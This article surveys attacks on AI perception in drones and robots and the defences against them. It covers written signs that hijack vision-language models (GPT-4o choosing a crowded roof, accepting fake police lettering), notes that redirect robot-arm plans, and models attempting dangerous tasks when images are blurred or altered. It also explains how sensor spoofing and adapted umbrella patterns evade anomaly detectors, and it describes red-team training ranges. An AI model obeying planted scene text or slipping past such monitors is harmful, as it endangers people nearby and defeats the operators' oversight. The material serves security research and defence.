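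Wording mattered more than colour in landing tests against GPT-4o. Signs with wording from an earlier method and optimised colours misled the model in only 6.3% of tests. Signs with phrases from the new search and plain colours misled it in 25.5%, and the full method reached 72.8%. But the plain-colour test used every phrase on the list, so part of the increase from 25.5% to 72.8% may have come from choosing the best phrase. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the researchers, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) that they don't yet understand why a sign's appearance has this effect.

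### Choosing a roof and finding a police car

In the landing task, a drone has to make an emergency landing in a city, and the model has to pick the safer of two roofs from the drone's camera image. One roof is empty and the other is crowded. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof, and the attack succeeds if the model chooses that roof.

CloudTrack, the second system, searches for an object the operator describes in words. A detector first marks all objects of the right kind, such as cars, and a vision-language model then checks which one fits the description. In the test, the operator wants to find a Santa Cruz police car, and the attacker puts false police lettering on a civilian car. The attack succeeds if the model accepts the civilian car as the police car.

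Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public parameters. Each cell in the table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer without a sign, then how often it did so with one.

| Task | Model | Images used in the search | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% / 72.8% | 0% / 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 | 15.5% / 66.4% | 21.9% / 52.2% |
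| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0% / 92.0% | 0% / 91.0% |
| CloudTrack | InternVL2.5 | 14.5% / 92.5% | 15.0% / 66.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a best result of 95.5% for CloudTrack, but the highest figure in the results table is 92.5%. UC Santa Cruz repeats the 95.5% figure and gives 68.1% for landing instead of 72.8%.

On new images, the signs affected GPT-4o much more than InternVL2.5. InternVL2.5 chose the crowded roof in 21.9% of the new landing images even without a sign, so the sign raised that rate by only about 30 percentage points, compared with 71 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reads text better, which would make the more capable model easier to mislead.

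The CloudTrack result is closer to an ordinary forgery than to a hijacked command, because the lettering gives no order and a person might also mistake a car marked as a police car for a real one. The model's error was in recognition, unlike the ground robot's. The correct answer for the test images was that no car matched, so the result doesn't show whether the model would choose the decoy over a genuine patrol car. The tests also scored only answers to still images, and no drone was flown to see whether it would follow the wrong car.

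The researchers did test landing in a closed loop, using AirSim. The simulated drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign saying it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, and all of them replayed the same flight path towards the same two roofs. The test therefore shows that the model's false answer can lead the drone to land on the wrong roof, but the 92% rate can't be assumed to hold in other places.

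### Printed signs, rain and random noise

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and placed them in front of the ground robot. They photographed the scene with the robot's camera in different positions and light, and counted how often each model gave the command to proceed. GPT-4o did so in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the vehicle ahead and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign.

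For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs, so the results don't show how a harmless sign would have affected the models. The explanation quoted earlier does show that GPT-4o had read the attack sign. A drone would usually see a sign from much farther away than the robot did. From a height of 40 metres, the letters on an ordinary sheet of paper would be smaller than a pixel in the simulated camera of Shrestha and colleagues.

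The researchers added artificial rain to the images after inserting the signs, to test whether bad weather would protect a drone by making the signs harder to read. The success rate against GPT-4o stayed at about 72% for landing and fell from 91% to 80% for CloudTrack. Against InternVL2.5, it rose by about 10 percentage points in both tasks. The researchers don't report how often InternVL2.5 was wrong in rain without a sign, so the rain itself may have caused some of the errors counted as successful attacks.

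Random camera noise also had little effect on a newer system, in a study that involved no attacker. In *ProtoVis-Nav*, Sui, Hou and Liu (2026) built a navigation program on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The program uses images from a simulated drone's forward and downward cameras, along with a written description of the destination, to predict the next point on the route. With noise added to the images, the share of flights that stopped within 20 metres of the destination fell from 50.78% to 49.51%. The difference is about 18 flights out of 1,410, which could easily be due to chance.

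This result doesn't show whether the model can resist images that an attacker has chosen. An attack that uses a written sign doesn't depend on faint pixel changes. A model that can recognise a street through noise can probably read a large sign through it too, so this kind of robustness could even help the attacker.

Another experiment by Sui and colleagues suggests that plausible but wrong visual information does more harm. Their model forms an internal representation of the part of the image it is about to fly towards. When the researchers replaced this with the representation from a different flight, the success rate fell from 50.78% to 41.09%. They made the change inside the model, and it is untested whether an attacker could cause a similar error through the camera.

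### Reading a note and acting on it

Samarakoon and colleagues tested simpler signs, without searching for the best wording or colours. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked a model to plan the next movement of a robot arm. They used printed notes on the table to try to change the plan. The 20 notes fell into four groups: false labels, new sorting rules, messages presented as coming from an operator or a safety system, and direct contradictions of the command. A harmless greeting served as a control.

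A note counted as successful if the model chose the object and basket the note was meant to make it choose. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that claimed authority and notes that ruled out the correct basket worked on all three models.

The study tested 567 combinations of model, scene, command and note ten times each, for a total of 5,670 trials. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so repeating the trials adds little independent evidence. The repeats mainly show that the result didn't depend on a few lucky attempts.

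The more useful finding concerns the models' written explanations. A note rarely succeeded unless the explanation mentioned it, but models often mentioned a note without following it. The success rate therefore depends on two things:

success rate ≈ share of trials in which the model notices the note × share of those in which it follows the note.

Suppose one model detects 10% of notes and follows half of those, while another detects every note and follows 5% of them. Both attacks succeed 5% of the time, but a larger note could make the first model much more vulnerable and would hardly affect the second. This difference could matter a great deal for a drone, because a sign looks larger as the drone approaches. The researchers measured this difference by looking for keywords in the models' explanations, which may not reveal everything that influenced the answer.

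### Tests of newer models

By late 2026, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 are several generations old. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, a Russian news report from November, describes RoboSpoof, a test of much newer models. The test covered GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. Each model controlled a real two-armed robot and received new images from three cameras after every action.

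The researchers gave the robot five dangerous tasks, such as pouring water into a toaster or making someone a drink from a bottle of bleach. The correct response was always to refuse. They tested each model with clear images, blurred images, and images altered to make the danger look harmless. For example, they changed the toaster into a saucepan and gave the bleach the label of an ordinary drink.

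| Images | Attempts at a dangerous task, out of 300 trials |
|---|---|
| Clear | 81 (27%) |
| Blurred | 263 (88%) |
| Altered | 291 (97%) |

The 97% result is less surprising, because pouring water into what looks like a saucepan is reasonable. The results with blurred images are more revealing. These images contained no false information, but too little detail to identify the objects. Gemini 4 Argon still attempted the task in 45% of blurred trials, and the other four models did so in 97% to 100%. Antipov notes that another AI model judged whether the robot had attempted each task, and that nobody checked the final positions of the objects. The percentages therefore measure dangerous decisions rather than accidents.

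In RoboSpoof, the dangerous request came from the user, and the researchers changed the video data instead of placing signs in front of the cameras, so the study did not test instructions hidden in the scene. It also can't show whether newer models are better at ignoring a sign, and its success rates for GPT-4o may be too high or too low for them.

The reaction to blur is the finding most likely to apply to drones. Vibration, fast movement or a dirty lens can blur a drone's images without any attacker, and *Giving AI a Headache* showed that an attacker can blur them with sound. A model that doesn't stop when it can't identify a bottle might also approve a roof for landing when it can't tell whether there are people on it. This is a guess, because choosing a landing site is a different task from refusing a harmful request, and a drone with a low battery can't wait safely as a robot arm can.

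### Attacks described in words

*α³-SecBench* tests language models as drone controllers but gives them no images. At each step, the model gets structured text with the drone's telemetry, sensor readings, network conditions and the results of its last actions. To simulate an attack, the test program adds a list of symptoms and a hint about the affected part of the system and the type of threat. For an adversarial patch, the model therefore reads a report that something is wrong instead of seeing the patch. The results can't show whether a model would notice the patch in an image or follow instructions written on a sign.

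The study compared 23 models on 100 simulated missions and counted an alarm as timely if it came within three steps of the start of the attack. Many models raised an alarm in nearly every mission, but every mission included an attack, so a model that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. The study does not report how often the models raised false alarms on normal flights.

The models' next actions are more informative. Safe responses included hovering, landing, returning home and slowing down. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised an alarm in 99% of missions and responded safely in 87%. GPT-5.2 Chat also raised an alarm in 99% but responded safely in only 41%. Claude Opus 4.5 raised an alarm in 100% and responded safely in 18%. GPT-4o similarly described the danger and then commanded the ground robot to proceed.

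These rates need some caution because they exclude missions in which the model's output was unusable, 20 of the 100 for Claude Opus 4.5. The described procedure also counts a safe response only after an alarm, yet the table lists safe responses in 68% of missions for Gemini 3 Flash and alarms in only 28%.

### Defences against signs

The simplest defence is to remove all text from the image before the model receives it. Burbano and colleagues object that robots often need to read. A self-driving car, for example, has to obey a stop sign or a road worker's board. In the slides for the conference version of *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), they add that genuine signs can also move, so a fixed list of known signs isn't enough. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction could work in a household, where it's known who may give the robot orders, but not on a public street or in a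 disaster area.

They also suggest training models to resist signs and adapting mathematical guarantees developed for patches. They argue that the model ultimately has to judge whether an instruction suits its mission and surroundings. The paper tests none of these defences, leaving them to future work.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences: a warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene, a second query to check the plan against the original command, and a program that masks text in the image. All three made the notes much less effective, though how much varied by model. The defences didn't harm performance on the sorting task, but the researchers warn that they might do so on tasks that depend on reading labels.

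Masking text would therefore impair some drones more than others. A drone choosing an empty roof probably doesn't need to read anything, but one looking for a police car by its markings needs to see them. The tests used the same 20 notes with and without the defences, so they don't cover an adaptive attack. An attacker who can query the defended system, as Burbano and colleagues assume, could search for a sign that works despite the defence.

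## Detecting a false image in flight and falling back safely

Masking text can protect a drone from written signs, but not from a false distance or a shrinking box. A more general defence checks whether the perception system's output makes sense, however the attacker produced it. Man, Muller and colleagues argue for this approach in *That Person Moves Like A Car* because a defence built to recognise one kind of altered image fails when a new kind appears. A consistency check compares an estimate with information from another sensor, another model or earlier frames, and raises an alarm when they disagree.

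### Comparing one estimate with another

Comparing two sensors can reveal an attack that affects only one of them. If the distance to a wall is 20 metres based on the camera image but 10 metres based on radar, at least one measurement must be wrong. The second sensor can also be another camera. *AD²* describes a detector for self-driving cars that learns how images from cameras with overlapping views normally fit together. The detector can reveal that an attacker has altered the data from one camera. A printed pattern is harder to detect this way because both cameras photograph the same pattern.

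Comparing two different models can expose a false image from a single frame, because a pattern computed for one model often fails on another and the two may disagree. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) compares a tracker's box with the object parts that a second program finds, such as a person's head, torso and limbs. The detector raises an alarm if it finds a box without matching parts or parts without a matching box. It also checks that the parts move plausibly from frame to frame.

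Man and colleagues built PercepGuard, a detector that uses a neural network to predict an object's type from how its box moves and changes shape over several frames. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction doesn't match the perception system's label. For example, if the system has labelled a truck as a person, the box will probably still move like a truck. PercepGuard can't help when a pattern hides an object completely, because there is then no box to check.

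### The residual test and its false alarms

Many consistency checks use a residual test. The flight software predicts the next measurement from the drone's recent motion and commands, then subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement. The difference is the residual r. If σ is the normal standard deviation of the residual, the test raises an alarm when

r²/σ² > T,

where T is a threshold that the developer chooses. *Control invariants* are a related method. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025), this method adds code to the control program that compares the aircraft's actual state with the expected one.

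Suppose σ is 0.2 metres and the residuals follow a normal distribution. With T at 6.6, the test raises an alarm when the measured position differs from the prediction by more than about 0.52 metres. This happens by chance in 1% of checks. A drone that checks twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour, so it would raise 72 false alarms in that time. If one flight hour in a thousand included an attack, there would be about 72,000 false alarms for every attack.

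Raising the limit from 0.52 to 0.76 metres would reduce false alarms to about one an hour, but it would also let larger errors pass. Developers could instead require two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, false pairs would occur about 0.7 times an hour. Errors in successive images tend to be similar, so the actual rate would be higher. Waiting for the second check also takes half a second, during which a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres.

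A slow attack can avoid triggering the alarm. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that residual tests detect sudden jumps well but miss a slow drift until the accumulated error is large. The filter accepts each small error and adjusts its next prediction to match, which keeps the residual small.

Cumulative tests combine the residuals from many checks. In the example above, an error of 0.3 metres is too small to trigger a single check. If it persisted over ten independent checks, the average residual would be 4.7 times its normal standard deviation, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. This works only if the prediction doesn't drift along with the false measurements.

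### When the attacker falsifies every input

An attacker who controls all the relevant data can make the false inputs agree with each other. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) demonstrated this in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, using the PX4 autopilot in Gazebo. Their simulated drone had a satellite receiver, inertial sensors and a camera, which it used to follow a marker on a moving ground vehicle or to land on it. They checked for anomalies with a residual test and a neural network, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate.

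They falsified the images and the sensor data together so that both described the same physically possible flight. The drone strayed up to 3 metres from its course when following the vehicle and 1 metre from the marker when landing. At those points the vehicle left the camera's view. Over ten runs of each mission, both detectors raised alarms in about 1% of checks, the same rate as without an attack.

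The detectors did much better when the researchers falsified only the images. In one mission, the residual test had a 79% chance of detecting a deviation of 0.4 metres and always detected one of 0.6 metres. In the other, it had a 65% chance at 0.4 metres and an 81% chance at 0.5 metres. The satellite and inertial data still reflected the drone's true movement, so they did not match the images.

Khazraei and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector is more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than in normal flight. An attack meets this definition if the false data have exactly the same statistical distribution as normal data, because no detector can then tell them apart. In the earlier example, the drone would still raise 72 alarms an hour, but they would carry no information about the attack. More checks on the same data wouldn't help, so the drone needs a source of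 information that the attacker can't falsify.

The attack requires the attacker to read and replace both the images and the sensor data before they reach the controller, and to know how the aircraft moves. Someone with only a printed pattern can't do this, so inertial and satellite data can still expose many attacks that only change the scene. The false data must also start close to the true values to avoid detection. When the initial error in the following mission was ten times as large, the detection rate rose from about 1% to 26% for the residual test and 55% for the neural network.

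Drones in a swarm can have a similar weakness. They can check their satellite positions by measuring how far apart they are, but if an attacker shifts every position by the same amount, the distances still match. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) adds absolute position references to some of the drones. When all these references drifted in step with the attack, a simple test detected it only 12% of the time. Calibrating the test on data from a clean period raised the rate to 97%. In a simulated swarm of eight drones, the method reduced the position error from 10.1 to 0.39 metres.

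*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes software designed to guarantee safe flight even if some sensor data are false, without assuming in advance that any particular sensor is trustworthy. In a test on a real drone, the software kept the aircraft safe under a sensor attack that otherwise caused unsafe behaviour. The guarantee can't hold if an attacker controls every input, so some of the data must remain correct.

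### Three detectors and a patterned umbrella

Inertial sensors measure the drone's own movement, so they can't show whether the person it follows is walking away. FlyTrap, the patterned umbrella that shrinks a tracker's box, exploits this. Xie and colleagues tested it against the detectors PercepGuard, VOGUES and VisionGuard, and also computed adaptive versions of the pattern for the first two. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

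| What the camera recorded | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| A person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| A person with an ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| The original FlyTrap pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| A pattern adapted to the detector | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard detected the original pattern fairly often but almost never detected the adapted one. Its designers had also tested adaptive attacks, which lowered its detection rate from as high as 99% to 85.6%. The rate returned to 99% when they gave the detector the vehicle's speed and its speed relative to the object. Xie and colleagues tested a version that used only the boxes, so it is unclear how well PercepGuard would detect the adapted pattern with speed data.

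Speed data could help a following drone detect a false image. If the drone flies 5 metres towards a person and the box around them doesn't grow, the person must have moved 5 metres away. During one recorded attack, the DJI Mini 4 Pro flew forward at 5 metres per second, so the person would have had to run away at that speed to explain the box's size.

VOGUES detected 88.8% of the original attacks, but an ordinary umbrella also set off the alarm 66.3% of the time, probably because it covers the body parts that the detector looks for. For three of the four trackers, the adapted pattern caused fewer alarms than the ordinary umbrella. An operator therefore couldn't use the alarm to distinguish an attack from someone carrying an ordinary umbrella.

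Muller and colleagues reported much better results in their own tests on driving and video surveillance, where the detector caught 94.06% of physical attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 3.29%. Xie and colleagues had to retrain one part of the detector, which Muller's team had not released, and they adapted the system to follow a single object, so the original might have done better. Even without an umbrella, though, a false-alarm rate of 3.7% would mean about 266 false alarms an hour at two checks a second.

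*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack detector designed for self-driving cars. It predicts the vehicle's next state from its recent movement and looks for unexpected changes. An attack on an object detector often works in some frames and fails in others, which can make the vehicle move erratically. But a misled tracker tends to stay misled, so the drone moves smoothly towards the umbrella. VisionGuard raised no alarm during the simulated attack at any threshold tested, even those at which it raised false alarms during normal flight. This comparison used only one attacked flight and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long.

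The attacker lost little effectiveness by adapting the pattern. In the digital tests, the original pattern succeeded in 53.6% of frames on average, compared with 57.3% for the patterns adapted to PercepGuard and 48.0% for those adapted to VOGUES.

These results show why researchers should test every defence against adaptive attacks, including cheap ones. PercepGuard and VOGUES both argue that evading their detectors would be expensive, estimating that an attacker using projected light in daylight might need a projector costing about $375,000. A printed umbrella needs no projector, because sunlight makes its pattern visible.

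### Independent distance sensors and approach limits

A drone can limit the damage from an attack without recognising it. Suppose it follows a person at 10 metres and an umbrella halves the height of the tracker's box. From the box, the drone estimates a distance of 20 metres, but a radar or laser scanner still measures 10. The drone could raise an alarm, or it could refuse to fly closer than a set distance to anything the second sensor detects.

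That limit has to allow for braking. If the drone must stop at least s metres from a person, it has to start braking at a distance of

s + v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. In the recorded attack, the Mini 4 Pro was also descending at 2.5 metres per second, so its total speed was about 5.6 metres per second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it would need about 5.6 metres to stop. To stay 2 metres from the person, it would have to start braking at 7.6 metres. At 2 metres per second it would need only 1.1 metres to stop, so a lower speed limit while following people would also help.

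A minimum distance of 2 metres would keep the drone out of reach of the umbrella, but not of a net gun with a range of 9 metres. Drones designed to follow a person at about 2 metres, such as the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, couldn't stay 9 metres away and still work as designed.

The second sensor also has to fail independently of the first. A stereo camera is a poor check on another camera because the same bright light can disrupt both. A laser scanner is better, but Sharifi and colleagues note that specially designed three-dimensional objects can mislead cameras and laser scanners at the same time. They add that many low-cost drones have only ordinary cameras. An approach limit can also let anyone stop the drone by holding an object in front of it.

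### Mathematical guarantees and computing cost

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no patch up to a certain size can change a model's answer. One method, developed by Levine and Feizi, has a model classify many narrow bands of the image separately and then takes a vote, so a patch can change only the votes of the bands it touches.

Suppose an image is 200 pixels wide and the model classifies 200 overlapping bands, each 20 pixels wide, with one vote per band. A patch 30 pixels wide can touch at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 bands. Changing a vote from the leading answer to its rival narrows the lead by two, so the patch can narrow it by at most 98. If the vote is 160 to 40, the lead is 120 and the patch cannot change the answer. If the vote is 140 to 60, the lead is only 80 and the patch might change it.

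The guarantee disappears if the patch is too large. In this example, even a unanimous vote can't protect against a patch wider than 80 pixels, or 40% of the image's width. A tracker processes only the area around its target, and an umbrella in front of the target could easily fill that much of it. The method is also slow because the model has to run 200 times per image. At 5 milliseconds per run, each image would take a second.

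Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues survey certified defences for classifying images, detecting objects and labelling pixels, and describe unsolved problems. Xie and colleagues knew of no certified defence for trackers. Another type of defence for trackers removes small changes from each image by repeatedly computing gradients, but they consider it too slow for a drone in flight. Slow processing can itself make a tracker lose its target.

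Consistency checks generally need less computation, but the amount varies widely. PercepGuard processes only four numbers per box, or 40 over ten frames, while VOGUES has to analyse the images. Muller and colleagues report that VOGUES ran at 23 frames per second on a laptop with a graphics processor, but the times they give for the individual steps add up to 0.071 seconds, which would allow only 14 frames per second if the steps ran one after another. A small drone also has to run its tracker and navigation software, often on a weaker computer.

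Sharifi and colleagues rate the resources needed for image filtering as low, for checks between sensors or over time as moderate, and for adversarial training as high. Filtering, which includes blurring and compression, can remove faint changes, but according to Xie and colleagues it doesn't stop patterns computed to work over many views. Sharifi and colleagues note that researchers have tested few defences on real small drones, where vibration, limited power and the need for fast decisions make detection harder. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) measured the power and computing needs of one detector and found it practical for use in flight. That detector monitors sensor data and commands for unusual sequences, which is a simpler task than analysing video.

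### What the drone does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the drone has a safe way to respond. Every response depends on information or equipment that the attack, or a second attack, may have affected.

| Response | What it needs | When it may be unsafe | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | A correct position estimate and enough battery | The camera that holds the drone in place is under attack | A stationary target |
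| Climb | A correct height estimate and clear air above | Trees, a bridge or another aircraft is overhead | A drone too high to do its job |
| Land | A clear, flat site | People, traffic or water are below | The drone itself |
| Fly home | A correct position and a clear route | Satellite positioning is also false or unavailable | An abandoned mission |
| Hand over to a pilot | A working radio link and an attentive pilot | The drone is moving fast, or the pilot receives the same false image | A distracted pilot |
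| Use another sensor | A sensor the attack hasn't affected | The software rejects the correct sensor | Control through the remaining sensor |

Hovering can make an attack worse, even though it seems the most cautious choice. A drone that holds its position by camera can drift with a moving pattern on the ground. Sharifi and colleagues warn that hovering in a hostile area also exposes the drone to further attacks. They say most commercial drones follow fixed rules when they lose satellite positioning, instead of switching smoothly to another method of navigation.

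Climbing may help against a pattern on the ground, because the camera captures less of the pattern's detail from higher up. Climbing doesn't help if the false information concerns height. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes false satellite signals that make a drone's altitude seem too high, so it descends and eventually lands. A drone could also make the opposite error and climb too far.

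Their solution is to switch to a second controller designed for emergencies. If the software can't tell which sensor is false, this controller ignores all of them and predicts the altitude from a physical model of the aircraft. If it can identify the false sensor, it continues to use the others, which gives slightly better results. A prediction without measurements becomes less accurate over time, so this method only works for a short time. Identifying the false sensor can also be difficult, because a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can show this, provided the attacker hasn't affected two of the three.

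A pilot needs time to understand what has gone wrong, and a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres in 3 seconds, so it should slow down before handing over control. If the attacker has altered the video stream, the pilot may see nothing unusual. False alarms make the pilot's task much harder. A pilot supervising ten drones, each with 72 false alarms an hour, would get one every 5 seconds on average.

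False alarms can also disrupt a mission. If a drone has 72 false alarms an hour and hovers for 10 seconds after each, it loses 12 minutes of every flight hour. If it lands after every alarm, an attacker can disrupt the mission just by triggering the detector, and with VOGUES an ordinary umbrella could be enough to do that.

A drone can reduce this risk by responding in stages. It can first slow down, which disrupts the mission little and gives the software time to make more checks. If the disagreement continues, the drone can keep its distance, switch sensors or call a pilot. It can then land only if it can't fly on safely. This way, a single alarm doesn't end the mission, although an attacker can still slow it.

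Many recovery methods rely on landing areas chosen before the flight, but people or vehicles may have moved into them since. Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, use a vision-language model to choose a site during the emergency. A conventional program first finds flat surfaces in the image from a downward-facing camera. The model ranks up to five of them, the drone flies to the top-ranked one, and the model checks a close-up image before the final descent. The researchers report safe landings with acceptable delays in a simulated city.

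Researchers tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 to represent models running on the drone, on a nearby ground station and in the cloud. A larger model may reason better about a scene than one small enough to run on the drone, but it needs a connection that could fail in an emergency.

The method assumes that the camera and laser scanner are trustworthy during the landing, which is doubtful if an attack on the camera caused the alarm. In the CHAI study, a written sign made a vision-language model choose a crowded roof. The close-up check might not prevent this, because the same sign could still be in view. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose a separate program to verify that a chosen site is safe and reachable. They also suggest running the language model on different parts of its input and combining the answers by majority vote, much like the certified defence for images. They had not yet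 tested either idea.

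## Cyber ranges and red-team exercises for people who build and operate drones

When a drone's automatic fallback hands control to a pilot, the pilot may have only seconds to work out what has gone wrong. Pilots can practise for this, and engineers can practise attacking the drones they design. A cyber range, which is a simulated network or system for practising attack and defence, lets both train for conventional cyber attacks. Much of this training covers computers, passwords and radio links rather than false images.

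### How an exercise runs

An exercise starts with a scenario that sets out who the attackers are, what they want and which systems they can reach. The organisers build simulated copies of those systems, mostly as virtual machines. A red team attacks the copies, a blue team defends them, and a white team runs the exercise and adds prepared events called injects, such as a new alarm or an urgent question from a commander. The range records what the participants do, and the instructors use the record to score the exercise and review it afterwards.

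*ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that links separately built ranges, so that one exercise can combine civilian and military systems at several sites. Organisers use a structured language to specify the equipment to simulate and the sequence of events, injects and expected actions. Software turns this description into a running exercise. Simulated people can fill some of the roles. Red ones send phishing messages or flood the network, blue ones act as ordinary staff who may fall for the phishing, and grey ones browse the web and create files as background activity. A trainer can change their behaviour during the exercise.

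ACTING's automatic scoring uses four kinds of measurement: how long an action took, how many correct actions the trainee carried out, how closely the order of commands matched a model solution, and whether the trainee completed a task such as blocking a network port. Trainees can lose points for asking for hints. For written answers, the platform calculates

score = 0.8·similarity + 0.1·spelling + 0.1·clarity,

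where similarity compares the answer with a reference answer and all three values run from 0 to 1. An answer with a similarity of 0.9 and only 0.5 for spelling and clarity gets 0.82, while a perfectly written answer with a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.6.

This formula could be a poor way to mark a report on a drone incident, because software that compares sentences can rate "The camera was under attack" and "The camera was not under attack" as similar when their wording is nearly the same. An instructor would need to check that the report's conclusion was right.

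### ACTING's three scenarios

In the first scenario, someone leaves USB sticks containing malware where military staff will find them. The malware spreads through a command network shared by a joint headquarters, land forces and a navy. The attacker then changes calendars, supply databases and maintenance schedules, and falsifies the positions of units on a shared map.

The second scenario combines false satellite navigation signals with a later ransomware attack and trains satellite operators and ships' crews. The third covers the theft of classified information from a military base. Participants look for unusual logins, trace the intruder's path, isolate the affected machines and report up the chain of command, while the white team makes the simulated leak steadily worse.

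None of the scenarios mentions uncrewed aircraft or camera-based perception. The ones with false map positions and satellite signals come closest, because participants have to notice that plausible data are wrong. But in those scenarios, participants can look for malware or compare navigation data from several receivers. A printed pattern leaves no suspicious login or altered file, so they would need different evidence to find it.

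### What teaching simulators let trainees attack

Damn Vulnerable Drone is a free drone simulator with deliberate security weaknesses. It includes an ArduPilot flight controller, a second onboard computer that directs it, and a ground station connected by Wi-Fi using MAVLink, a common protocol for drone commands, according to Hackaday's *drone security*. Hackaday's *A Vulnerable Simulator For Drone Penetration Testing* (2025) counts 39 exercises, each with a walk-through that is hidden until the trainee asks for it. The exercises range from reconnaissance to attacks on firmware, the software built into the hardware. The project was still active in January 2026, the date of the latest contribution listed in OWASP's *Damn Vulnerable Drone*.

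These descriptions cover networks, the control link and firmware, but it is unclear whether any exercise misleads the software that interprets the camera's images. Reading or blocking a video stream would not mislead that software, which would still correctly interpret any images it received. An exercise on perception would need a detector, tracker or depth program whose output affects the simulated flight, as in researchers' closed-loop tests.

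Classroom courses also concentrate on computers and communications. Ringzer0's *UAS Cybersecurity* covers firmware, wired and wireless networks, and credentials, then how to retrieve and analyze flight logs. Its instructor, Ronald Broberg, also led a workshop on hacking a small quadcopter at a trade show in San Diego. He told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024) that he mainly wanted to raise awareness among engineers who design drones. *Development of a Laboratory Platform for UAV Cybersecurity Education*, which focuses on threats to wireless links, describes teaching resources as limited, especially for practical work.

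### GARD: testing models against deception

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes that directly address deception of AI. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to develop defences that work against broad classes of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's public products include Armory, software for testing defences, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs for research on printed patches.

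Armory's *Scenarios* and *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* give results for several tests relevant to drones. The results date from about 2020 to 2023 and apply to the models of that time. The defences in the table (image or video compression) were simple baselines, not the best that GARD's researchers produced.

| Test | Score | No attack or defence | Attack | Attack with compression |
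|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying overhead scenes, faint pattern | Accuracy | 93% | 6% | 40% |
| Classifying overhead scenes, visible patch | Accuracy | 93% | 23% | 21% |
| Detecting objects in simulated overhead images, weaker patch attack | Mean average precision | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Detecting objects in simulated overhead images, stronger patch attack | Mean average precision | 0.65 | 0.05 | No result |
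| Following a pedestrian in simulated video | Overlap with the correct box | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Compression helped against the faint pattern but not against patches. Even without an attack, it reduced the detector's score from 0.65 to 0.59 and the tracker's from 0.59 to 0.50. The stronger patch attack raised the number of false objects per image from about 3 to 56. An operator would probably notice 56 false boxes on a screen, so the attack that produces the lowest score may not be the hardest for a person to recognise.

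The tests with simulated images used few examples, ranging from 20 images to 20 videos for the results in the table, and no aircraft reacted to the errors. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that GARD's seventh evaluation inserted patches into the images digitally instead of rendering them as part of the scene.

In the threat model for GARD's overhead classification test, the designers assumed that an operator watched the system passively or not at all, so they allowed changes that someone would miss at a quick glance. They did not test whether real operators would miss these changes, or whether training would help.

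GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024, and the Pentagon requested no money for it for 2025. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The original Armory is now only for GARD participants, and its developers direct everyone else to a newer version, armory-library, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*.

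### SABER: attacking whole systems in the field

The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to create a red team that can test AI-controlled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic military conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the military should be able to deploy these systems within one to three years. It says the programme is needed because practical demonstrations are lacking, as researchers have usually tested attacks in much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

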